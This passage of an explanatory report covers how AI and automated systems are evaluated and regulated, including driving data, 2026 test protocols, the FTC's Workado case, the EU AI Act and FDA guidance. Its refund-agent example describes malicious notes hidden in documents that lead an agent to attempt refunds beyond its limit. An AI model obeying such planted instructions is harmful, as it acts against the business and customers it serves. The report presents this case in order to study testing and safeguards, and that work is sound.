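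Lin and colleagues discuss two American sources of data. California has required companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes. Lin and colleagues describe several ways a comparison based on such data can fail.

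Disengagements may not reflect the ability that people want to compare. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will record many disengagements and perhaps few crashes. Its disengagement rate partly measures caution, so a rival with a lower rate is not necessarily safer.

Crash data may lack a measure of exposure. NHTSA's crash counts, for example, do not include miles driven, so a large fleet can look dangerous merely because it is large. Even with mileage, serious crashes are too rare for most fleets to provide good evidence. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that its rate is no higher.

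The domains may differ. Companies choose their own roads, cities, weather and hours, and these affect the rate as well as the system does. In this invented example, each fleet drives 10 million miles:

| | Fleet A: miles | Fleet A: crashes per million miles | Fleet B: miles | Fleet B: crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9 million | 2 (18 crashes) | 2 million | 1 (2 crashes) |
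| City | 1 million | 10 (10 crashes) | 8 million | 8 (64 crashes) |
| **All roads** | **10 million** | **2.8 (28 crashes)** | **10 million** | **6.6 (66 crashes)** |

Fleet B has a lower crash rate than fleet A on both types of road, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because it does most of its driving in cities, where both fleets crash more often. On a route split equally between motorway and city, the expected rates would be 6.0 for fleet A and 4.5 for fleet B.

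A statistical test would not reveal that the overall comparison is misleading. The overall difference, 28 crashes against 66, is far too large to be chance. The differences on each type of road could easily be chance, because they are based on few crashes, such as fleet B's two on motorways. A careful buyer would conclude only that the data don't show fleet A to be safer.

Finally, companies may gather the data differently. One may learn of every bump from its vehicles' sensors, while another relies on customers or the police to report crashes. If fleet A's data included only half of its crashes, its true overall rate would be 5.6. According to Lin and colleagues, the federal data can also include unverified details and several reports of the same crash. California's disengagement reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The state has since changed its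 reporting rules, which makes it harder to compare years.

Studies that match crashes to mileage avoid some of these problems. Lin and colleagues discuss one that compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers. They consider this stronger evidence than raw counts, but the comparison still depends on how well the human benchmark matches the places and conditions in which Waymo drove.

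### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write down a comparison's assumptions in an *evaluation contract* before interpreting the data. The contract has one clause for each kind of failure except the fourth, differences in how companies gather data, which has one clause on recording events and another on who controls the evidence. The last column below applies the clauses to the two invented fleets.

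| Clause | What the evaluator must state | For fleets A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability to compare, and why the measured event represents it | Avoiding crashes that injure someone, not avoiding disengagements |
| Exposure | The opportunities for the event to occur | Miles driven with no person at the wheel |
| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | Motorways and city streets separately, then weighted by the buyer's route |
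| Capture | How people detect, classify and share events | The same crash definition and sensors, with duplicate reports removed |
| Governance | Who has the data, who chose the comparison, and how independent they are | Both companies give an outside analyst their mileage and crash logs |

The evaluator starts with the claim or decision and works back to the evidence it needs, whereas companies more often start with the data they have. Lin and colleagues add that a company should plan the contract before deployment, because mileage by road type may be impossible to recover later if the vehicles didn't record it.

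The governance clause is the hardest to satisfy. The company that operates a fleet usually has the best data on mileage and failures, and also the most to gain from a good result. The Waymo comparison was possible because Waymo had access to its own mileage. Lin and colleagues would let operators take part, because excluding them would often make a serious evaluation impossible. They recommend open methods, outside audits, controlled access to data and, where feasible, independent replication.

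Nobody has tested the proposed contract yet, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't specify how closely two fleets' domains must match for a comparison to be good enough, so two companies could complete every clause honestly and still disagree about whether the remaining differences matter.

### Domains drawn to flatter a system

A maker that chooses its system's operating domain can leave out conditions the system handles badly. A driving company, for example, could exclude rain, night and roadworks and then report an excellent safety record. The record would be true, and the precise domain would make it more persuasive.

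A narrow domain can be legitimate. A shuttle that works only in daylight on one route may be exactly what a town needs. Exclusions become a problem when they cover part of the buyer's intended use, so the first check is to measure how much of that use falls inside the domain. If the domain also excludes rain, and it rains on a third of the days when the town needs the shuttle, the safety record doesn't cover those days and the town needs another plan for them.

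Testers should also count the cases that the system refuses. A weld-inspection system that always answers UNKNOWN never passes a defective weld, but it saves no work and scores only about 10 out of 100 under the organisers' scheme. This check works only if the difficult images stay in the test, because the system loses no points for refusing images that the maker has already removed as "outside the domain".

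Leaving the operating domain can itself be dangerous. If a car hands control to a person just before a crash, the crash might not be counted in the car's record, so evaluators should include crashes that happen shortly after a handover. They should also test whether the system detects that it is leaving its domain, and what it does next. Arbaretier and colleagues describe a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which a vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, for example when the driver doesn't take over in time.

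It also helps if the manufacturer doesn't design its own evaluation. In the procedure that Arbaretier and colleagues propose, the manufacturer supplies the operational design domain (ODD), but the evaluation team proposes the scenarios, metrics and pass thresholds. The manufacturer can still exclude difficult roads from the ODD, but it can't also choose the easiest tests on the roads that remain.

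Under French rules, an automated road transport service runs on a predefined route or area, and approved outside bodies assess the safety case for the whole system before the service opens. These bodies can compare the declared domain with the actual junctions, traffic and weather there. A private car is much harder to check in this way, because nobody knows in advance where its owner will drive it.

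## Protocols that limit, withhold or expire a result

A declared operating domain specifies where a system should work. Testers still have to decide what to measure there, when a person should take over, what to do about cases the test can't cover, and how long a result stays valid after someone changes the system. Several protocols published in 2026 set rules for these decisions. Most have been tried only on an invented example, a simulation or a single benchmark.

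### Turning workplace concerns into measurements

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes *context specification*, a process carried out before any testing. It turns the concerns of the people who will use, manage or be affected by a system into things an evaluator can measure. Like the evaluation contract for driving data, it starts from the decision, but the people in the workplace say what the decision depends on.

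Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that is considering an AI tool for hiring. The tool ranks applicants for the safety-critical job of rail operations controller and includes a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about candidates. The vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlists. The staff want to know whether the tool will save time or create rework, whether it will shift liability onto frontline workers, who will benefit and who will bear new risks, and whether employees will rely on it too much and lose important skills.

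The evaluation team first specifies that it wants to measure over-reliance on the tool, then describes how this could arise in the office. Recruiters have many applications and little time, so they may simply accept the top-ranked candidates, and a chatbot summary may shape their opinion before they read the application. The ranking may also give too little weight to the skills needed to manage disruptions.

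Finally, the team lists what it needs to find out, such as how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, and whether anyone records the overrides. The answers, and any gaps in them, go into a short document called a Context Brief, which evaluators use to choose their methods.

This work already rules out some kinds of evidence. For example, a benchmark without people can't measure over-reliance caused by time pressure, so the operator has to watch recruiters at work or stage a realistic trial. If the software doesn't record overrides, the operator can also fix that before launch. Otherwise nobody will be able to count them later.

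The brief does not explain how to interpret the results. A low override rate, say 3%, could mean that recruiters trust the tool too much or that its rankings are good. The operator could find out which by planting obviously bad rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch. Holmes and colleagues say that their process produces targets for measurement, not final metrics. Their example is hypothetical, and they leave trials in real organisations to future work.

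*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a plan for gathering this kind of evidence through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. In FRAME's "testing sandbox", large panels of remote participants do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what happened, including when they worked around the AI or gave up on it. A program runs the same tasks as scripted chatbot sessions. People and a language model then label both sets of results with the same categories, and a "metrics hub" turns the labels into indicators, such as how much rework the AI caused.

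Running the same tasks with and without people is a good design, and Bean and colleagues used it to find that medical chatbots did much better alone than with users. But a paid participant at home doesn't have a recruiter's workload or manager, so a panel could easily miss the over-reliance that worries the rail operator. Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME as infrastructure they are still developing, so for now it is a plan for collecting evidence.

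### Letting a system act alone only when it is confident

In many workplaces, people will review some of an AI system's work and let the rest through. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which work to review and to test whether the combination of AI and human review is good enough (*READY or Not*). In the version they tested, the system finishes each task and states how confident it is. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the organisation accepts the result. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

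Let $c$ be the share of cases that the system handles alone, $s$ its success rate on those cases, and $h$ the success rate on the cases that people review. The overall reliability is

$$R = c \times s + (1-c) \times h.$$

Suppose $c$ is 60%, $s$ is 97% and $h$ is 95% (invented numbers). The overall reliability is $0.60 \times 97\% + 0.40 \times 95\% = 96.2\%$. If $h$ is only 85%, it drops to 92.2%, even though the AI system is the same. An organisation can't assume that $h$ equals its reviewers' usual success rate, because they see only the cases the system was unsure about, which are probably harder than average.

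The organisation sets a target for $R$ before testing, whereas Utah's phased review of prescription renewals had sample sizes but no pass marks. Evaluators use half of the test cases to find the threshold that meets the target with the least human review. They then test that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for $R$ reaches the target.

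Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 cases from CliniCARE-Bench, a benchmark that several of them had helped to build. Each case asks a question about a patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system answers yes or no, or says that the data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous. The target was 76%. These are five of the results:

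| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Overall reliability | Lower bound | Lowest $h$ at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

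(Accuracy alone comes from the first half of the cases and the other columns from the second half.)

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted whether it was right. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy of all 16 systems but was the only one that did not qualify. Its overall reliability was just above the target, but 375 cases were too few to be confident that it would stay above it.

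The other 15 qualified, although Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only because people reviewed every case. Its stated confidence took just five values, so evaluators had few thresholds to choose from, and none was good enough.

A threshold may meet its target partly by luck on the data used to choose it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the data. Across a range of targets, 95% of these thresholds met the target on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin.

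No one reviewed these cases for the study. The researchers assumed that $h$ was 90%, and all of the results depend on that assumption. Their full table, which gives the lowest $h$ at which each system qualifies, shows that 12 of the 16 systems would still qualify if $h$ were 80%, but only five would at 75%. An $h$ that low is plausible, since reviewers can be swayed by an AI's wrong answer. Chatrath and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. A hospital could measure $h$ by having clinicians review a few hundred of the cases that its threshold would send them.

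The target was also low for clinical work. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, so it would have saved clinicians little effort. No system could exceed 90%, the assumed success rate of the reviewers.

A good average can still include bad decisions that nobody checks. Sonnet 5's confidence was high enough for it to act alone on 264 of the 375 cases, and the published figures imply that it was wrong on 43 of those 264. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a wrong audit. The framework lets an organisation add a separate limit on severe errors, which a hospital would probably need.

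### Withholding a score where the comparison fails

A test can also fail to produce the evidence needed for a score, especially when the system's own decisions determine what testers see. If a delivery robot never takes the stairs, a week of flawless deliveries provides no evidence of how well it climbs them. But a report that lists "no faults found" for every part makes its stair-climbing look fine.

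In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) propose that evaluators refuse to give a score in such cases, report distinct results separately, and renew the reference data when conditions change. They tried this on a simulated system, dividing its decisions into 24 parts by time, stock level and market. They ran the system under three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations to check. To look for faults, they compared its current behaviour with a reference recording of its healthy behaviour.

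A combination could enter the comparison only if the healthy system had used that part often enough in at least 14 of 15 reference runs. Of the 72 combinations, 55 met this requirement, but one of them was dropped because the later runs contained too little matching data. The other 18 combinations, including the dropped one, received no score, and Zhu and Chang count this as a result of the evaluation. A report covering only the 54 scored combinations would omit that a quarter of the combinations went unchecked.

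The 55 combinations covered 20 of the 24 parts. When the researchers planted no fault, the test reported no false faults in any of the 20. An exact calculation put the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate of false reports at 13.9%, below the 20% limit the researchers had set beforehand. Counting all 54 combinations separately would have lowered the bound to 5.4%, but results for the same part at different levels of demand are related, so the researchers based their claim on the 20 parts. The estimate that 5% of parts would drop out for lack of matching data is equally rough, because it comes from one part in 20, with an interval from 0.1% to 24.9%.

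A test can have a low rate of false reports and still miss real faults. When the planted faults affected about 15% of a part's normal activity, the test detected them in none of the 54 combinations. At 30% it detected them in 13 or 17, depending on how the researchers had placed them, and at 95% it detected them in all 54. A result of "no fault detected" therefore helps rule out large faults in busy parts but does almost nothing to rule out small ones.

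To stop readers from stretching the results, Zhu and Chang published a table of what each may and may not support. In plainer words, it says:

| Type of result | What it answers | Forbidden inference |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Did the test run as planned? | That the system or the theory passed |
| Operational safety | Is the upper bound on false fault reports within 20%? | That the false-alarm rate is at most 5% |
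| Coverage | Where was there enough evidence to test? | That coverage passed a mark chosen afterwards |
| Hypotheses about the system | Did each prediction pass, fail or lack enough data? | That one overall verdict covers them all |
| Maintenance | Does the reference need renewing? | That an alarm means there is a fault |

The last row matters because of a second alarm, which checks whether conditions still resemble the reference data. That data came from the middle level of demand, where the alarm went off in none of 15 fault-free runs. It went off in 29 of the 30 fault-free runs at higher or lower demand, where conditions really had changed. The total alone, 29 of 45 runs, would make the alarm look wrong 64% of the time.

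The evidence for refusing unsupported scores is fairly good within this simulation, because the researchers fixed the rules before the final test. The evidence for renewal is much weaker. The researchers checked only that the software could rebuild its reference from old data, so nobody knows whether fresh data would make the comparisons sound again. The cut-offs, such as 14 runs out of 15, come from this one simulator and shouldn't be copied elsewhere.

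Zhu and Chang warn that the parts left unscored for lack of data will often be those that serve few people. If nobody follows up, the evaluation will disclose its gaps, but the same small groups will go unprotected every time. A deployer therefore has to decide how to handle unscored cases, for instance by sending them to a person or running extra tests.

### Giving evidence an expiry date

An organisation that changes its AI system has to decide which old test results still count, because repeating every test after every change is expensive and repeating none is dangerous. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a middle course in which each piece of evidence is recorded with the exact system version tested, a review date, an optional expiry date, and the components on which the result depends.

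The paper illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In the first test, three of 20 malicious notes hidden in documents got the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. The company adds a separate server check that blocks such refunds whatever the agent does. In 60 forced attempts, no refund gets past the check, so the upper end of the 95% interval is 6.0%, within the 10% that the company had set for a pilot. (An earlier test had also found no failures, but with only 25 attempts the upper end was 13.7%, so it didn't count as support.)

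The company still limits the agent to 5% of customer requests for 30 days. It has forbidden any unauthorised refund and has no evidence yet from conditions similar to live use.

What happens to the evidence after a change depends on how large the change is and how much the result relies on the changed component. These are the default rules:

| How much the result depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
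|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the old result can support the existing permission until a deadline, but can't justify giving the agent more authority. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer counts, so the claim it supported becomes unresolved and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider the decision.

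Applied to the refund agent, the rules give:

| Change | Test of refunds above the limit | Test of access to other customers' data | Monitoring drill | Drill on detection speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the data-access control | No effect | Retest | No effect | No effect |
| Minor model update | Retest | Review | No effect | No effect |
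| Major model change | Invalid | Retest | Review | No effect |

Even a major model change therefore voids only one of the four results outright, but Chatrath and colleagues' protocol requires the organisation to rerun the agent after any material change to it. Their rule requires more testing, but it doesn't rely on anyone having listed the dependencies correctly.

That list is the weak point in Srivastava's scheme. If a team forgets to list the prompt as something a result depends on, changing the prompt won't trigger a retest. If the list is empty, the rules require a retest after any change larger than a patch, but they can't detect an incomplete list. Someone also has to decide whether a change is a patch, and changing a few words in a prompt can sometimes alter an agent's behaviour a great deal. A long series of patches could also add up to a different system without voiding any result.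 Srivastava acknowledges this last problem and suggests that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes.

Nothing in the scheme has been validated in practice. Every number in the refund example is invented. The paper presents its default rules as illustrations and recommends that each organisation set its own.

### Whether a release score predicts failure

An organisation may want all this evidence combined into one number for the release decision. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes such a number and, unusually, checks whether it predicts later failures. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software used in the study.

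The score combines four marks out of 100: the agent's behaviour in tests ($E$), the quality of its instructions and other context ($Q$), its compliance with rules ($C$), and the organisation's control over it ($G$). With equal weights, it is their geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = (E \times Q \times C \times G)^{1/4}.$$

Some serious faults also cap the score at 64, just below the 65 needed for a conditional release. A score of 85 or more counts as fully ready.

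The study compared 12 configurations. Each used one of three language models, worked in either healthcare or finance, and had either weak or strong instructions and controls. The software calculated each configuration's score from 25 test turns designed to provoke mistakes, then gave the configuration an exam of ten different turns. Eight configurations failed the exam and four passed.

Of the 32 possible pairs of a failing and a passing configuration, the failing one scored lower in 31 and tied in the other, which gives an AUC of 0.98. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the score predicts failure.

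But the same software supplied the test turns and judged the answers for both the score and the exam. A type of failure that it can't detect would be missing from both, and a quirk in its judging would affect both in the same way. Using different turns shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of questions, which in Kane's terms is evidence for generalisation, not extrapolation. To learn whether the score predicts failures in use, someone would have to compare it with complaints, reversed transactions or other records that the software didn't produce.

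The comparison was also easy, because all six configurations with weak instructions and controls failed. Knowing only which configurations had the weak set-up would give an AUC of 0.88. The pattern of passes was identical in healthcare and finance, so the 12 configurations provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

The study doesn't show that the combined score is better than a plain behaviour test, either. In the published table, every failing configuration has a behaviour mark of 52.04 or less and every passing one has 96 or more, so behaviour alone separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1. This contradicts Bousetouane, who reports an AUC of 0.80 for behaviour alone and argues that the other three marks add information. The cap made no difference in this sample, because every configuration with a serious fault already scored below 57.

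A combined score can hide poor behaviour. A healthcare agent with the weakest model failed the exam, scoring 52.04 for behaviour but 92 or 93 for everything else. Its combined score was 80, the same as that of a finance agent that scored 96 for behaviour and passed. Good documentation had offset the healthcare agent's poor behaviour, although the geometric mean is meant to limit this. Of the six configurations that scored high enough for at least a conditional release, two failed the exam.

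In a larger set of 10,000 test turns, the medium-sized model made a serious error on 49.8% of turns with weak instructions and controls, but on 0.5% with strong ones. The largest gain therefore came from changing the system around the model. The result also depends on the company's software, and the turns were deliberately difficult, so neither figure estimates the error rate in normal use. Still, a difference this large is a good reason to tie test results to a whole configuration, as Srivastava proposes, rather than to a model's name.

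### The objection of cost and box-ticking

A manager could reasonably object that these protocols take a lot of work and may produce little except paperwork. By the rule of three, about 30 trials without a failure can support an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate, but an upper limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. A major model change could then void the result, and a vendor may make several such changes in a year.

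Many organisations also lack the people to complete a Context Brief well, and a small company might fill one in by guessing. Holmes and colleagues note that organisations carrying out AI impact assessments can lack the expertise to question staff properly, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

Some of this work takes little effort or can be shared. Once a system has completed its test cases, evaluators can try many confidence thresholds on the saved results without running it again. Automated trials can often repeat overnight, so even a few hundred may take little effort. FRAME's founders hope that organisations will share its trials instead of each building their own. Low-stakes uses also need much less evidence, as Cook and Hatala argued for medical tests. Measuring how people behave, including whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes, takes the most effort.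 Organisations will be most tempted to replace this measurement with an assumption.

The objection that these protocols can become box-ticking is harder to answer. Srivastava admits that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor, and that an approval step may be a formality. Zhu and Chang warn that a passed check can create false assurance. Coston and colleagues preferred open questions to a checklist because of these same worries.

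A protocol is harder to treat as a formality if it can produce an unwelcome result. Zhu and Chang's rules left a quarter of the combinations without a score, and one of the most accurate systems failed Chatrath and colleagues' test. But researchers lose nothing by refusing a score in a study, while a company with a launch date has a reason to lower the target, call a large change a patch, or assume that its reviewers are right 90% of the time. The company would be much less tempted if it fixed these choices before the test and had someone outside the project approve them.

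Trials could settle whether the benefits justify the work. Srivastava proposes studies, none of which has been run, to test whether teams can keep such records with acceptable effort, whether the records ever change a decision, and whether the rules block releases that experts consider unjustified without blocking many that they consider sound.

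## What the law requires of a stated accuracy

A company can test its system carefully and still advertise the score for a use the test did not cover. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made a similar allegation against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, though Workado had not run the test itself.

### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

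Workado advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. It sold unlimited use for $49 a month, and its customers were mainly marketers, advertisers, students and other writers.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took its 98.3% from their tests on academic text. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado also advertised the detector for text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4, although all the AI-written text in its training data came from ChatGPT.

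In Kane's terms, the extrapolation failed, as it did when Doctronic cited an urgent-care score to support prescription renewals. Here, the published results that included the favourable figure already included the unfavourable evidence.

When the FTC announced the case, it described the 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint shows that 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, not its accuracy. If that figure and the 74.5% come from the same test, and half of the texts in it were AI-written, the specificity $s$ follows:

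$$\frac{53.2\% + s}{2} = 74.5\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 95.8\%.$$

The detector would then wrongly flag about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The complaint makes the narrower and more defensible claim that a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected learns little more from the tool than from a coin toss.

An editor deciding whether to reject an article has a different problem. If one article in ten were AI-written, people would have written about two in five of the articles the detector flagged, for the same reason that most sepsis alarms are false. The detector is a poor basis for either decision, but a reader couldn't tell why from either the 98% or the 53% figure.

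### What the FTC's order requires

These are all allegations. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court ruled on the 98% accuracy claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 lists only two findings, which identify the company and confirm the FTC's jurisdiction. The case shows what the FTC is willing to challenge, but not how a court would rule on another company's claim.

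The order binds Workado for at least 20 years, and each violation can cost the company up to $53,088. Any claim Workado makes about how well its detection products work must not be misleading, and the company must have "competent and reliable evidence" for it. This means tests or other professional evidence that qualified people produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered alongside all other relevant evidence, so Workado would find it hard to justify quoting the 98.3% while ignoring the 74.5%.

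Workado must have the evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim, so a favourable later test can't excuse an earlier advertisement. An accurate figure can also go out of date. If new chatbots write text that the detector misses, Workado will have to stop repeating the old figure.

The record-keeping rules come close to requiring a written validity argument. Workado must keep documents that explain why it chose its methods and metrics, how it kept training data out of the tests, and why the test data suit the expected uses. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims.

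The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Workado could sell a detector that is right 74.5% of the time on marketing text if it said so and had the evidence. The order also doesn't restrict customers, so a school could buy that detector, know its true accuracy, and still punish students based on its output.

Customers may also be unable to check the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado publish a statement of the supporting evidence on its website. The final order omits this requirement, although one of its clauses still refers to it. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined on the grounds that the order already required sufficient evidence.

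### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The FTC acted after Workado made its claim, whereas the EU's AI Act requires evidence before a company sells a system that the Act classes as high-risk. This class includes many systems used in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as MRI scanners.

The duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*. Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines this as the use that the provider (the company that develops and sells the system) intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising all help to establish this purpose. A provider that advertised a high-risk system for one use would therefore struggle to defend it with tests for another. Intended purpose is broader than an operational design domain, because it covers what the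 system is for as well as the conditions in which it works.

Three articles turn this into duties concerning a score:

- Under Article 9, the provider must test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose.
- Under Article 13, the provider must tell deployers what level of accuracy it has tested and they can expect, which metrics it used, and what foreseeable circumstances could change the result.
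- Under Article 15, the system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life.

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Commission has defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform "the task for which it has been designed". This is different from the share of correct answers. They give the example of a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always answered "no" could score about as well and be useless.

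The Act also requires providers to list their metrics, explain why they suit the particular system, and report its accuracy for the groups of people it is meant to be used on.

### What the separate duties settle

Article 15 of the Act treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements. Robustness concerns errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and cybersecurity concerns attackers. A provider therefore can't make up for missing evidence of accuracy by passing an attack test, or for weak defences by showing high accuracy. According to *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the levels of all three should be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so stability alone doesn't make a system fit for that purpose.

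The Act doesn't say how accurate a system must be. Suppose the provider of a melanoma detector decides in advance that catching 70% of melanomas is enough, and the detector catches 72%. Setting the threshold in advance prevents the provider from lowering it after a bad result, but the provider could still have set it too low at the start, so someone has to judge whether 70% was appropriate.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that can each change whether a system passes: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. These choices involve value judgements as well as technical ones. Scoring a system by its share of correct answers, for instance, gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm.

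Separating the duties also doesn't show whether the provider has measured the right thing. If a provider defines a hiring tool's accuracy as how often it agrees with past recruiters, the tool might score well by repeating their mistakes. Article 10 of the Act does require providers to address their assumptions about what their data measure, so an inspector could at least challenge a poor assumption.

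The Act's biggest gap is that it doesn't generally require deployers to show that acting on a system's output does more good than the alternatives. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor performance, and some, mostly public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Cizek separates establishing what a score means from defending its use. The Act comes close to this division by having the provider do the first, but it leaves out much of the second.

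No one outside the company has to examine the evidence before most sales. Providers can usually assess their own compliance if they keep extensive documentation. Authorities can inspect it later and impose fines of up to €15 million.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

Providers don't yet have to meet these requirements. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems embedded in products it is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

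The technical standards were also unfinished in early 2026. European standards bodies were drafting prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness that will cover how to select, measure and validate metrics. A provider that follows an officially adopted standard would be presumed to comply with the matching legal duties, although it could show compliance another way.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to describe procedures and let providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies decide what level of accuracy is acceptable. They found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or court decisions explaining what level is "appropriate". In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still listed Commission guidelines on risk management and on the high-risk requirements as forthcoming.

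### Context of use in American drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts with the decision that a model will inform. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), applies only to AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes drug discovery, and medical devices have their own guidance.

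The draft describes how to judge whether a model is credible for a *context of use*, meaning its specific role and scope in answering a particular question. A company first defines the question and the context of use, then assesses the risk. It plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate.

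The risk depends on how much the model influences the answer compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples.

| | Monitoring trial participants | Checking the volume in vials of a drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's role** | It alone decides who can go home after a dose | It checks every vial, and staff separately measure a sample from each batch |
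| **Influence** | High | Low |
| **Consequence of a wrong decision** | High, because the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| **Model risk** | High | Medium |

A model can therefore need stronger evidence in one role than in another, even with the same score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trial participants would have the reaction, and the model identifies 95% of them. If it decides alone, one of the 20 will go home on average. If a doctor also reviews everyone the model calls low-risk and catches half of its misses, this will happen about once in every two trials of that size. (These numbers are invented.)

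The AI Act uses a similar idea to decide which systems are high-risk. Under Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a system with a listed sensitive use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't provide a method like the FDA's for relating that level to the model's influence.

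The FDA's advice on testing addresses several weaknesses seen in earlier cases. It advises companies to test on data independent of the training data and applicable to the context of use, and to report a confidence interval with every performance estimate. If a person will work with the model, it advises companies to test the two together, which makers of medical chatbots often haven't done.

If the evidence falls short, the company can give the model a smaller role instead of seeking a better score, either by adding other evidence or by narrowing the context of use. It can also test more rigorously, add training data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or abandon the context of use.

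The FDA draft does not appear to have been finalised, since it was still marked as a draft in a federal listing in July 2026. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, and companies could use another approach that met the law.

### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, October 2026) proposes a more general procedure, called a Validity Case, for public and private services that materially affect people's rights or opportunities. The three researchers, at Ashoka University in India, derive it from a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. That judgment concerned information about people. The researchers extend it to what institutions infer from that information, but this is their own argument and not settled law.

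A Validity Case has three duties: to substantiate the claim behind a decision, to rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and to give people an effective way to challenge and correct the result. Responsibility for the evidence is divided:

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Provider | Supply evidence of what the system can do and its known limitations |
| Deployer | Justify using it on these people, in this setting, with this decision rule |
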